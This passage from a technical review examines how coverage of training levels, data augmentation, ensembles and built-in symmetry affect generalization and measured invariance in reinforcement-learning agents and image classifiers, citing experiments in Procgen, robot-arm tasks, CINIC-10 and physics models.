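The theorem limits only the gap, so an agent can satisfy it and still play badly. For example, an agent that ignores the screen has no information about which level it is in and therefore no gap, but it scores poorly on every level. Garcin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Procgen. Of the sampling methods they compared, the one that directly favoured levels where this information was low had the smallest gap and the worst final test scores.

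The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the gap. An agent with more level information can still have the smaller gap, because its actual gap may be far below its bound.

A newer theorem does concern the score. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, studied agents that learn by copying an expert's demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible return is at most

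*RH* [*e*₁ + *e*₂ + √(*I*|*A*| ln(|*A*|/δ) / *m*) + ln(|Π|*m*/δ) / *n*]

Here *m* is the number of demonstrated tasks, *n* is the number of demonstrations per task, and *I* is the information about the task that the expert uses to choose actions. *R* is the maximum return, *H* is the number of steps in an episode, |*A*| is the number of actions, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from. The expert's errors contribute *e*₁, and the learner's failure to fit the demonstrations contributes *e*₂. Hiding information from the expert therefore improves the bound only if the expert can still perform the task well.

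This bound is too loose to be of much practical use as a number. In the Procgen game Maze, with up to 500 steps, four actions, 200 levels and δ = 0.05, the third term alone is about 47 even if *I* is only 0.1 nats, while the shortfall can't exceed 1 when the maximum return is 1. The theorem is more useful as a reason to try hiding information from the expert.

### Blindfolded demonstrators

Zisselman and colleagues tested this with people playing Maze and Heist. Some players saw the whole level, while others saw only the area immediately around the agent and had to search for the goal. The recordings always showed the whole level, so they differed only in how the players behaved. After training on demonstrations from 200 levels, agents that copied either group did similarly well on those levels. On unseen levels, agents that copied the players with the limited view did much better.

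Blindfolded players also took longer, averaging 51.6 steps per maze compared with 28.6 for the others. The researchers tested whether this extra data explained the benefit by training another agent on enough ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps, but that agent still overfitted.

That rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but not its variety, since a player who searches visits more of the maze. The researchers' robot experiments provide some evidence about variety. A person guided a robot arm to insert pegs into holes, and the robot learned from these demonstrations, which used two shapes of peg. The table shows its success rate on two new shapes and the entropy of the demonstrated states, a measure of how varied they were.

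| What the demonstrator saw | State entropy | Demonstrator's success | Robot's success, new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 3.17 | 100% | 20% and 17% |
| Some noise | 3.26 | 96% | 96% and 79% |
| Severe noise | 3.46 | 58% | 21% and 54% |
| Hole masked out | 3.52 | 100% | 100% and 96% |

Adding some noise greatly improved the robot's success but barely changed the entropy, which measures how varied the states were. Severe noise produced more varied states but worse results, probably because the demonstrator often failed. So variety alone doesn't seem to fully explain the robot's success, although entropy is a crude measure and might not reflect the particular states that matter.

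### How densely training covers a symmetry

Weltevrede and colleagues proved their 2025 theorem for policy distillation, the method used to train the students in Four Rooms. The theorem applies when the task has a symmetry that training covers only in part.

The main example is a simulated robot arm with two joints that must move its hand to a goal. The shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the goal, and its position is the context. Rotating the whole scene around the goal doesn't change how the joints should move, so the best policy is invariant to rotation.

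A symmetry group is a set of transformations that leave the right action unchanged. Applying two of them in a row, or undoing one, always gives another transformation in the set. All rotations around the goal form such a group. The four rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a subgroup, meaning a smaller group inside it. The agent trains on the subgroup *B* and is tested on the full group *G*. The number κ measures how far the farthest test transformation is from the nearest training one:

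κ = max over *g* in *G* of [min over *b* in *B* of ‖ψ(*g*) − ψ(*b*)‖]

Here ψ(*g*) is the matrix that applies the transformation *g* to the agent's observation. The double bars give the greatest distance between the results when two transformations act on the same observation of length 1. For two rotations that differ by an angle θ, this distance is 2 sin(θ/2). If training uses *n* evenly spaced rotations, the worst test rotation lies halfway between two of them, π/*n* radians from each, so

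κ = 2 sin(π/2*n*)

A smaller κ means denser coverage of the symmetry. The theorem limits the student's shortfall from the best return on unseen contexts to

*K* (κ*C*₁ + *C*₂/√*N*)

with a chosen probability. The student can be an ensemble of *N* networks. *K* depends on how sharply rewards, transitions and actions can change and on how much weight the agent gives later rewards. *C*₁ depends on the data and the network design, and *C*₂ also depends on the random starting weights and the chosen probability.

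### Why an ensemble can be invariant when its members are not

The κ term comes from *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024), which proves that an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks becomes exactly invariant if it trains on every transformation in a finite group, although the individual networks generally do not.

In this limit, the ensemble's prediction depends on how similar the new input is to each training input. Rotating both inputs leaves their similarity unchanged, so rotating a test image by 90 degrees has the same effect as rotating every training image by 90 degrees the other way. If the training set already contains all four rotations of each image, this only changes the order of the images, and the prediction stays the same. This holds for any test image, including one unlike the training images.

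Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that the networks don't have to be infinitely wide. Their proof requires that neither the network design nor the distribution of starting weights favours one orientation over another. It also covers random augmentation if the transformations are drawn evenly from the whole group. The result still holds only for the average over infinitely many networks.

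Gerken and Kessel proved that when training covers only a finite subgroup of a continuous group, transforming an input by any element of the full group changes the infinite ensemble's output by at most κ times a constant that depends on the input. The invariance can therefore extend to unfamiliar inputs, but it becomes less reliable for rotations far from those in training. They tested this by training networks on rotated pictures of clothing and then having them classify handwritten digits. Denser training rotations made the predictions more stable under arbitrary rotations. With 16 training rotations, more than 90% of random rotations left an ensemble's prediction unchanged.

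To derive a bound on returns from this lemma, Weltevrede and colleagues assume that every state the best policy visits in a test context is a transformed copy of a training state. The infinite ensemble has learned the right action for the training state, so the error in its action in the test state is at most proportional to κ. A finite ensemble adds the second term, and the smoothness assumptions convert the bound on action error into a bound on lost return.

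A student that responded to each region of the circle separately could also do well when the training rotations are close together. Such a student also counts as approximately invariant under the theorem. In this setting, coverage produces the invariance and determines its precision.

*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) tests whether networks can learn about rotation from some objects and apply it to others. Perin and Deny trained three kinds of image classifier on digits at eight angles but left out the upright pose of one digit. The classifiers did much worse on the missing pose than on other test images. They improved when the training angles were closer together, as Perin and Deny's theory of infinitely wide networks predicts.

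### The robot arm results

To test the theorem, Weltevrede and colleagues trained single students on two, four or eight evenly spaced shoulder positions, tested them at positions all around the circle, and averaged the returns over 20 runs.

| Training positions | κ | Return in training | Return on unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

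Test returns rose as κ fell, as the theorem suggests. Going from two positions to four nearly halved κ and halved the generalization gap, from 0.78 to 0.39. Going from four to eight also nearly halved κ, but it shrank the gap to just 0.05. κ alone therefore doesn't predict the size of the gap, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem sets only an upper limit.

Each added position also adds a context, so the number of contexts alone would have predicted the same ranking. Because the experiments measured returns rather than how much the student's actions changed when the scene rotated, they don't directly show that the student became more invariant.

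Averaging over more networks raised the test return without new data. With four training positions, the return was 0.78 for a single student, 0.86 for an ensemble of 10, and 0.98 for an ensemble of 100. Ensembles also helped in the Four Rooms experiment.

### Which assumptions the experiments break

The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, a teacher that acts optimally in the training contexts, and actions that are single numbers. It also assumes Lipschitz continuity, which means a change in a state or action can change the next state, the reward or the policy's output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

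The robot arm experiment used small networks, with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. Each action was two numbers, one per joint, and the reward was not smooth. The teacher in the first experiment did meet the requirement, because the researchers wrote an optimal policy by hand. In Four Rooms, most of the assumptions fail, including the symmetry itself.

The smoothness condition is stricter than it looks. It requires

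γ*L*_T(1 + *L*_π) < 1

where γ is the discount applied to rewards at each step, *L*_T limits how fast differences between states or actions can grow in one step, and *L*_π limits how strongly the policy responds to a change of state. If γ is 0.99 and *L*_T is 1, *L*_π has to be below about 0.01. Such a policy would hardly respond to what it observes.

The bound also may not shrink as training covers more rotations. *C*₁ depends on the training data, and part of it grows with the size of the dataset, which could offset some of the fall in κ. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that denser coverage and larger ensembles help.

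### Random poses helped as much as symmetric ones

The comparison of random and symmetric poses mentioned earlier comes from a second version of the robot arm task, in which the arm's starting pose also varied. The four training contexts had the same four shoulder positions as before, each with its own random pose. Weltevrede and colleagues compared two ways of adding 12 starting poses at these shoulder positions. The symmetric set repeated each of the four poses at the other three positions, so every pose appeared at all four rotations. The random set used 12 new poses.

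| Training data | Return in training | Return on unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Original four contexts | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| With 12 symmetric poses | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| With 12 random poses | 1.14 | 0.49 |

The symmetric poses reduce κ from 2, its value when training includes no rotated copies, to 0.77. The random poses do not complete the rotational symmetry, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement from them. If completing the symmetry were what mattered, the symmetric poses should have helped more than the random ones. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that more varied data may help in general.

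The result weakens the case that rotational invariance explains the gain, but doesn't rule it out. The symmetric set covers rotations more completely, but it contains only four different poses relative to the shoulder, while the random set contains 16. The test varies both rotation and pose, so the two sets may have had different advantages of about the same size. With 20 runs per condition, the experiment also can't rule out a difference of about 0.05 in either direction, which is half the gain.

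## Measurements of invariance inside trained agents

Some researchers have tried to measure directly what an agent has learned to ignore, since a higher score on unseen levels doesn't show this. They examine the agent's internal representation, the list of numbers a layer of its network produces for each observation, or change part of the picture and record how the action probabilities respond. These measurements test different kinds of invariance, and an agent can have one kind without the others.

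### Three kinds of measured invariance

Imagine a game in which the agent stands at a fork and an arrow shows which way to turn. Each level has its own pattern of walls. The game picks the arrow's direction, the background and the player's colour at random in every episode, and only the arrow matters. A researcher could run three tests:

- **Level test:** does the representation reveal which level the agent is in?
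- **Background test:** does the representation change when only the background changes?
- **Output test:** do the action probabilities change when any irrelevant feature changes?

An agent passes a test if the answer is no.

| What the representation contains | How the agent acts | Level test | Background test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow and walls | Follows the arrow | Fails | Passes | Passes |
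| Arrow and background | Follows the arrow | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Arrow and player's colour | Follows the arrow, but always turns left if the player is blue | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Arrow only | Follows the arrow | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Nothing | Always turns left | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agents in the top three rows each fail exactly one test, so passing any two doesn't guarantee passing the third. The agent that responds only to the arrow passes all three, but so does the agent that always turns left, which is perfectly invariant and goes the wrong way half the time. A measurement of invariance therefore means little without evidence that the agent still responds to what matters for the task.

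The tests are linked in that if the representation stays exactly the same when the background changes, so do the actions computed from it. But real networks are only approximately invariant, and a small change in the representation can still change which action the agent chooses when two are nearly tied.

### Identifying the level from the representation

Garcin and colleagues ran a version of the level test on Procgen, because level information appears in the bound on the generalization gap. A PPO network has an actor, which outputs action probabilities, and a critic, which predicts the return, and the two usually share most of their layers. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify which of the 200 training levels the agent was in from the output of the last shared layer. The classifier computes a weighted sum of that output's values for each level and converts the 200 sums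 into probabilities. They trained it on one set of episodes and tested it on another set from the same levels.

The estimate of level information is

level information ≈ ln 200 + average of ln *p*(correct level)

where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct level. If *p* is always 1, the estimate is ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. If the classifier can do no better than give every level the same probability, the estimate is zero.

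A linear classifier can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, so apart from sampling error, the estimate can be too low but not too high. The estimate is still useful for comparing agents.

The table compares three ways of choosing which level to play next, with five training runs each. Scores are percentages of the test score under uniform sampling, averaged over the 16 games.

| Sampling method | Level information (nats) | Classifier accuracy | Training score | Test score | Gap |
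|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.31 | 49% | 153 | 100 | 53 |
| Favours levels with badly predicted returns | 2.61 | 35% | 170 | 130 | 40 |
| Favours levels with low level information | 2.00 | 19% | 113 | 97 | 16 |

Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so even an accuracy of 19% means that the representation reveals a lot about the level.

### Why the smallest gap came with the worst test score

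Compared with uniform sampling, favouring levels with little level information narrowed the gap between training and test scores by 37 points, but it also lowered the training score by 40. The test score was 3 points lower, which is within the range of chance, and far below the 130 that agents reached when training favoured levels with badly predicted returns.

Discarding information can narrow the gap and hurt performance because the features that identify a level are often the ones the agent needs. A maze's walls show which maze it is but also determine the route, so an agent that ignores them can't memorize the maze or solve it. In Dodgeball, the classifier's accuracy fell from 45% under uniform sampling to 6% when sampling favoured low information about the level. The gap almost vanished, but the agent scored only 1.0 on training levels and 0.9 on unseen ones, compared with 4.6 and 1.6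 under uniform sampling.

The lost information may not be the only cause. This sampling method also gives the agent less practice on levels that are easy to recognize, which could lower its scores even if its representation were adequate.

### How closely level information tracks the gap

Across all games and sampling methods, including two mixed methods, the correlation between level information and the generalization gap was 0.6, so level information accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the gap. Some of the correlation could come from differences between games, whose scores use different scales, but it was still 0.5 after Garcin and colleagues normalized the gaps.

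Comparisons within each game also support the link. When the agent trained more often on levels whose returns it predicted badly, instead of sampling levels uniformly, level information fell in 11 games, and the gap narrowed in ten of them. In the other five games, level information rose and the gap changed by at most 0.4 points. Test scores rose in all five, although the increases in Heist and Maze were small enough to be due to chance. An agent can therefore do better on unseen levels while its representation contains more information about the training levels.

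BigFish and Maze show why the effect varies. In BigFish, sampling badly predicted levels more often cut the classifier's accuracy from 67% to 17% and raised the test score from 4.2 to 11.5. Many BigFish levels look alike, but a few have distinctive backgrounds. An agent that recognizes one of those levels can learn where and when the fish will appear, which is useless on a new level. In Maze, the whole layout is always visible and differs between levels. The classifier's accuracy stayed above 60% with every sampling method, and the generalization gap hardly changed.

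Accuracy and level information can also move in opposite directions. In Heist, favouring low values of level information cut the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 38%, yet estimated level information rose from 3.68 to 4.08 nats. Accuracy depends only on the classifier's top choice, whereas the information estimate also penalizes confident mistakes. The classifier for the uniformly trained agent was right more often, but it must have given the correct level a very low probability when it was wrong.

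### Changing only the background

Raileanu and colleagues tested invariance to the background across all the Procgen games. They took observations from training levels and replaced the background with one from another Procgen game. This changes neither the rewards nor the effects of actions, so the policy should stay the same. The test is hard because some of the new backgrounds contain trees or planets that look like objects in the game.

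They measured the change in action probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when two distributions are identical and at most about 0.69 when computed with natural logarithms.

They also measured the cycle-consistency of representations in the network's second-to-last layer. They took one moment in an episode and found the moment with the most similar representation in another episode, which had the same layout but a different background. They then found the closest match to that second moment in the original episode. The starting moment is cycle-consistent if this final match is within one step of it. A stricter, three-way version also goes through a third episode.

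| Agent | Mean divergence of the policy | Two-way cycle-consistency | Three-way cycle-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.25 | 20.5% | 12.7% |
| RAD | 0.19 | 24.4% | 15.9% |
| DrAC | 0.16 | 27.7% | 17.3% |

The version of DrAC in the table selected its augmentation during training. Its policy changed about a third less than PPO's when the background changed. RAD, which trains on altered images without DrAC's invariance penalty, achieved two-thirds of that reduction, so augmentation alone seems to produce much of this invariance.

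The new backgrounds came from other games and the agents had not seen them in training, so the result suggests that the learned invariance extends somewhat beyond the altered training images. However, some augmentations recoloured the background, and the figures combine all the games, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from games where the agent trained mainly on cropped images.

Divergence can make a less decisive agent look more invariant, because a policy that gives every action a similar probability has a low divergence whatever the background. Cycle-consistency avoids this problem, because an agent that represents every moment identically has no meaningful closest match. But a representation can be perfectly cycle-consistent and still contain the background. If one number in the representation encodes the background and stays constant throughout an episode, it adds the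 same amount to every distance and leaves the closest match unchanged. The study also reports no returns for levels with replaced backgrounds, so it is unclear how much the reduced sensitivity contributed to DrAC's higher test scores.

### Separate networks for the actor and the critic

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* compared separate actor and critic networks with a shared PPO network in Procgen. It estimated how much information the representations contained about the level from the distances between nearby representations, a method that can detect relationships a linear classifier would miss. The separate actor had 20% less of this information than the shared network, and the separate critic had 35% more. The separate networks also scored higher on both training and unseen levels.

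Information about the level helps the critic predict the return, because the return depends on the rest of the episode, which differs from level to level. The best action often depends only on what is nearby. But when the actor and critic share a network, learning the level information that helps the critic also shapes the representation that the actor uses.

The researchers also measured how much of the level information available in the observations the actor's representation kept.

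| Training method | Networks | Level information kept by the actor | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Shared | 65% | Baseline |
| PPO | Separate | 52% | Better than shared PPO |
| PPO with DrAC's augmentation on the actor | Separate | 54% | Better than separate PPO |
| PPO with MICo on the actor | Separate | 85% | Generally worse |
| PPG | Separate | 76% | Better than PPO |

MICo trains the network to place observations close together if they lead to similar rewards. PPG periodically trains the actor's network to predict returns as well, using much larger batches of experience.

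Augmentation raised scores without a detectable change in level information, even though DrAC had made the policy less sensitive to the background in the earlier study. These results are compatible because an agent that ignores the background can still recognize a level by its layout. DrAC may therefore teach invariance to particular visual features without making levels harder to identify. The comparison is not exact, because the two studies used different versions of DrAC and different network designs.

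PPG kept more level information than PPO and still scored better. The researchers found that its extra training updates caused most of the increase in level information, but its scores improved only when those updates used large, varied batches. They infer that varied batches teach the actor features that predict returns in every level. This explanation fits their other results, but it means the total amount of level information is a poor guide to how well an agent generalizes.

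Even the best possible actor's representation may contain some information about the level. In the paper's example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones. Its representation needs only two values, "accept" and "reject". But if half the parts are defective in one level and a tenth in another, a "reject" makes the first level more likely. The representation would contain level information even though the agent had memorized nothing, so zero level information is not always the right target.

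### Testing what the representation keeps

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, introduced a measure that an agent can't satisfy by ignoring everything. They trained agents on simulated robot tasks with distractions such as random noise or videos in the background. For each observation, they measured the distance between its representation and two others. One came from an observation with the same robot state but different noise, and the other from a randomly chosen observation. Their denoising factor is

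(*d*_random − *d*_same) / (*d*_random + *d*_same)

where *d*_same and *d*_random are the average distances. It equals 1 if changing the noise has no effect on the representation but changing the robot's state does. It is about zero if observations with the same robot state are no closer together than random pairs. For a representation that never changes, both distances are zero and the factor is undefined.

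Luo and colleagues used this measure to study methods that explicitly train the network to give similar representations to observations that lead to similar rewards and future states. In principle, this should remove irrelevant noise. To isolate the objective's effect, they trained a separate network with it alone, on data collected by an ordinary agent. This network filtered out some noise, but less than a network trained to predict its own next representation. They conclude that the explicit objective has only a marginal benefit on its own.

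Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in each representation to a standard average and spread, improved both returns and the denoising factor for most methods, although it isn't designed to filter out distractions. In one task with a simulated finger, it raised the return of the DeepMDP method from 327 to 955 out of 1,000. A general aid to training can therefore increase measured invariance, which makes it harder to separate the effects of invariance from those of better optimization. These comparisons used the same kind of noise in training and testing, so they don't show whether the invariance would extend to unfamiliar distractions.

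### Interpretable features and the number of levels

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied which parts of the picture a CoinRun agent used. They traced the critic's prediction back to the third of the network's five convolutional layers and grouped that layer's channels into a small number of features. In an agent trained on many levels, they found features that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. In an agent trained on only 100 levels, the features responded to irrelevant background objects, and the predicted return rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the agent had memorized how many steps remained.

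These observations led them to propose what they call the diversity hypothesis, which holds that variety in the training data determines which features people can interpret. For example, if the arrangement of objects varies a lot, the network should usually develop interpretable features for objects, and without that variety it should not. To test this, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each. Two researchers then rated eight features per agent, judging whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the predicted return made sense. The table averages the results for both agents and both raters.

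| Training levels | Unseen levels solved | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

Every agent solved more than 99% of its training levels, so better play in training can't explain the higher test scores. The results suggest that seeing more levels taught the agents to rely on relevant objects. If so, coverage produced a form of invariance. But as the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the share of unseen levels that agents solved rose by 11 percentage points without any increase in interpretable features. Some of this early improvement may have come from wider coverage alone, or from changes the raters couldn't see.

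The ratings were also subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the graphs, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues describe the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

CoinRun's generator varies the layout of each level but uses only a handful of visual patterns. In line with this, the researchers found interpretable features for objects, while the network's earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorized combinations of colours. An agent can therefore generalize almost perfectly to new layouts without learning a general way to recognize a coin. When the researchers retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork, it could still solve the game by picking out small groups of pixels. Adding visual variety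 may not teach an invariance if the agent can still use a simple shortcut.

Even the agent trained on many levels was not fully invariant to the background. A curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall briefly raised the agent's predicted chance of success from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network misclassified the shape as a coin. The error didn't affect the agent's behaviour, so a test of its actions alone would have missed it.

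Hilton and colleagues also tested whether the agent actually used the features they had found, which a level classifier can't show. They edited the network's weights to remove the feature for buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while failures from other causes hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so examining a single feature can't reveal everything an agent responds to.

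## Evidence from image classifiers, where the two have been separated

Coverage and invariance tend to rise together in trained agents, so it is hard to tell which one raises the scores. Image classification allows cleaner tests. A classifier has no influence on which images it trains on, so researchers can add images without changing anything else. For simple transformations such as mirroring, they can also build a network whose output stays exactly the same when an image is transformed, whatever data it trains on. This gives the network invariance without adding coverage.

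### What an augmentation is worth in images

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured how many extra images an augmentation can replace. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on subsets of CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After removing duplicates they had 193,523 training images. Every network trained for 60,000 steps, however many images it had. Accuracy closely followed a power law,

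*f*(*x*) = *ax*⁻ᶜ + *b*

where *x* is the number of images and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted separately for each augmentation. If *f*_ref is the curve without augmentation and *f*_aug the curve with it, then

extra images = *f*_ref⁻¹(*f*_aug(*x*)) − *x*

The inverse, *f*_ref⁻¹, gives the number of plain images needed to reach a given accuracy, so this is the level-equivalent gain measured in images instead of levels.

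The augmentation with the largest peak benefit was TrivialAug, which applies a random choice from 14 changes of colour or geometry, combined with random crops and horizontal flips. With 50,000 training images, this combination helped as much as about 100,000 extra images. As the dataset grew, its benefit faded sooner than that of flips alone, which had a smaller peak but helped up to about 350,000 images, a figure extrapolated beyond the size of the dataset. The peak is also uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists the same combination as equivalent to about 144,000 extra images when training starts from 48,000, at the very edge of the measured range.

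The next table shows the value of several augmentations for networks trained on 48,000 images. A value of 2 means the network did as well as one trained without augmentation on twice as many images, 96,000.

| Augmentation | One altered copy replaces each image | New random alteration each time | New random alteration, tested on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 0.99 | 1.88 | 0.63 |
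| Vertical flips | 0.68 | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| Crops | 0.98 | 2.59 | 0.67 |
| Flips and crops | 0.99 | 3.79 | 0.25 |
| TrivialAug alone | 0.72 | 2.12 | No limit |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 | No limit |

The first column of numbers shows how well altered images replace real ones. A flipped photograph is almost as good as the original. A TrivialAug image is clearly worse, but the variety of such images more than makes up for this when there are few photographs. Geiping and colleagues explain the different rates of fading by arguing that unrealistic images start to hinder a network once it has plenty of real ones.

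In the last column, "no limit" means that, according to the fitted curve, no number of plain images would match the augmentation. The obvious explanation is coverage, because the corrupted test images include blurred ones, which are rare in CINIC-10, so blurring the training images helps much more than adding CINIC-10 images. In a game, a score that no number of training levels would match is therefore informative only if the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels.

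### Networks that ignore flips by construction

If flips helped only by teaching the network to ignore mirroring, a network that already ignored it should do as well without them. Geiping and colleagues built such networks in three ways. One averages the predictions for an image and its mirror image, in training and in testing. Another converts every image to a standard orientation first, and the third constrains the convolutional filters.

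All three networks with built-in invariance did better than an ordinary network trained without augmentation. With small and medium-sized training sets, they did worse than an ordinary network trained on random flips, and they caught up only as the training set grew. Measured by how many extra training images would give the same improvement, the benefit of built-in invariance grew with the size of the training set, while the benefit of augmentation shrank.

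Coverage can't easily explain the augmented network's early lead either. A network that treats an image and its mirror image identically learns nothing extra from having both in its training data, so any benefit from random flips must have come from their effect on the training process.

Geiping and colleagues suggest that this effect is noise. Random alterations make successive training updates differ more, and noisy training tends to end in a flat minimum, where small changes to the network's weights do little harm. Many researchers associate flat minima with better generalization. On CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs, random flips and crops raised the flatness measure from 11.4 to 16.3. When each update averaged over several altered views of the same image, which removes much of the noise, flatness was only 11.9. For the weaker augmentations, flatness also correlated with the number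 of extra images needed to match their benefit. These correlations don't show how much accuracy the noise contributed, but the comparison with invariant networks is hard to explain without a third cause of this kind.

### Augmentations unrelated to the data's symmetries

In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues took one photograph from each of ten classes and rotated it to produce all the images in that class. The network had to identify the photograph at angles it had not trained on. Flips and crops can't produce any image in this test set, since no rotation turns a photograph into its mirror image. Both still reduced the error, crops by a great deal.

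Upside-down photographs gave a similar result on CINIC-10. Training only on upside-down pictures helped as much as training on 5% as many upright ones. But adding an upside-down copy of each picture to the originals helped as much as adding 30% more upright pictures, even though the test pictures were upright. Neither coverage of the test set nor a useful invariance directly explains these gains. A network that tolerates crops may happen to tolerate rotations better too, or the added variety may make accidental details harder to fit.

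Geiping and colleagues also found that TrivialAug helped wider networks more, comparing each augmented network with an unaugmented one of the same width. The Swin Transformer, which has many vision-specific features, gained little, while the more general ConvMixer gained a lot. Augmentation seems to supply some of the assumptions about images that a general design lacks. If agents behave the same way, a study that uses one small network may underestimate how many levels it takes for the benefit of augmentation to fade.

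### Whether learned invariance extends to other images

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, tested whether invariance to rotation learned on one kind of image transfers to another. They trained fully connected networks on either MNIST (handwritten digits) or FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), with the training images rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. They then measured how much a network's outputs varied across the four rotations of a test image.

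The outputs varied little on new images of the kind the network had trained on. But as the digit network's outputs became steadier for rotated digits, they became less steady for rotated clothing. Lyle and colleagues point out that augmentation minimizes the average error on altered training images, which doesn't require the network to give the same output for every rotation of any other image. They prove that a linear model with a strictly convex loss becomes invariant, but the proof does not extend to deep networks. Averaging a network's outputs over the four rotations gives exact invariance on every image, and large ensembles can come close, consistent with the ensemble lemma.

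The result fits the coverage explanation well, since the network ignored rotation only where it had practised doing so. But some of the increase on clothing may have a duller cause, which a later study makes easier to see. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, measure departure from invariance as

*E* = average over images *x* and transformations *g* of *m*(*f*(*gx*), *f̂*(*x*))

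where *f̂*(*x*) is the network's average output over all the transformed copies of *x*, and *m* is a distance. A lower value means more invariance. For internal representations, they divide by the typical distance between the representations of different images, so a network can't get a low value merely by making all its representations similar. For the final class probabilities, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence without that correction.

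One study compared ordinary convolutional networks trained on rotated digits, networks with built-in rotation invariance, and untrained networks, with ten of each. On unfamiliar images, the representations of the networks trained on rotated digits were much more invariant than those of the untrained networks and only somewhat less invariant than those of the networks with built-in invariance. In their final outputs, however, the untrained networks were the most invariant, probably because they hardly respond to any change in their input, including rotation.

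Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance extends mildly beyond the training distribution, and that apparent invariance on very different images may just be insensitivity to them. Lyle and colleagues measured the variance of outputs without correcting for such insensitivity. Their digit network's outputs may have become more variable on clothing images partly because the network had begun to respond to those images at all. The networks also differed in design, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

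### Where a classifier's invariance comes from

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, asked how much invariance comes from augmentation and how much from variation already present in the training photographs. They studied a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, both trained on ImageNet. To measure invariance, they compared the distance between the representations of an image and an altered copy with the distance between the representations of two random images.

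Training without augmentation made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and lighting. It made them less invariant to rotation, which makes sense because the photographs are nearly always upright. The standard augmentation, which combines random resized crops with flips, added a little invariance to shifts but barely affected invariance to scale, even though the crops change the size of objects considerably. Networks were also more likely to become invariant to transformations that explained differences between photographs of the same class. Variation in the data was therefore the main source of invariance, and augmentation clearly added to it only for shifts.

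Random resized crops raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%, and random shifts alone raised it to 69.1%. These gains are large compared with the slight increase in measured invariance. A small average increase in invariance might matter a lot for images the network was close to misclassifying, but much of the gain may also have had little to do with invariance. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that the crops lowered accuracy in about 12% of the classes.

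Two studies found that networks can learn a symmetry from data, but that augmentation teaches it only partly. In *SEIS* (2026), augmentation raised an invariance score for ResNet-18's deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41, still far from exact invariance. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) studied networks that reconstruct fine detail in turbulent flow. These networks should be equivariant, which means that the output rotates with the input. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same. The equivariance error fell as the number of training samples rose, with or without augmentation.

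### Augmentation and built-in symmetry at larger scale

The largest comparisons come from physics and chemistry, where the symmetries are exact. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict the motion of colliding objects. They held computation fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000. Augmentation made an ordinary transformer as accurate as an equivariant one when examples were few and the network saw each one thousands of times, but it made no difference when the network saw each example only once.

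Augmentation helped only when training examples were repeated, as we would expect if it works purely by adding coverage. But even with unlimited fresh examples, the equivariant network's error was about half that of the ordinary network at every computing budget tested.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that such an advantage can grow. They trained networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. According to their fitted curves, ten times as much data divides the data-limited part of the error by about 2 in a network without built-in rotational symmetry and by about 5.6 in eSEN, the best equivariant network. When they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation made the non-equivariant network improve with computation just as it had on fresh data, but eSEN's lead kept widening.

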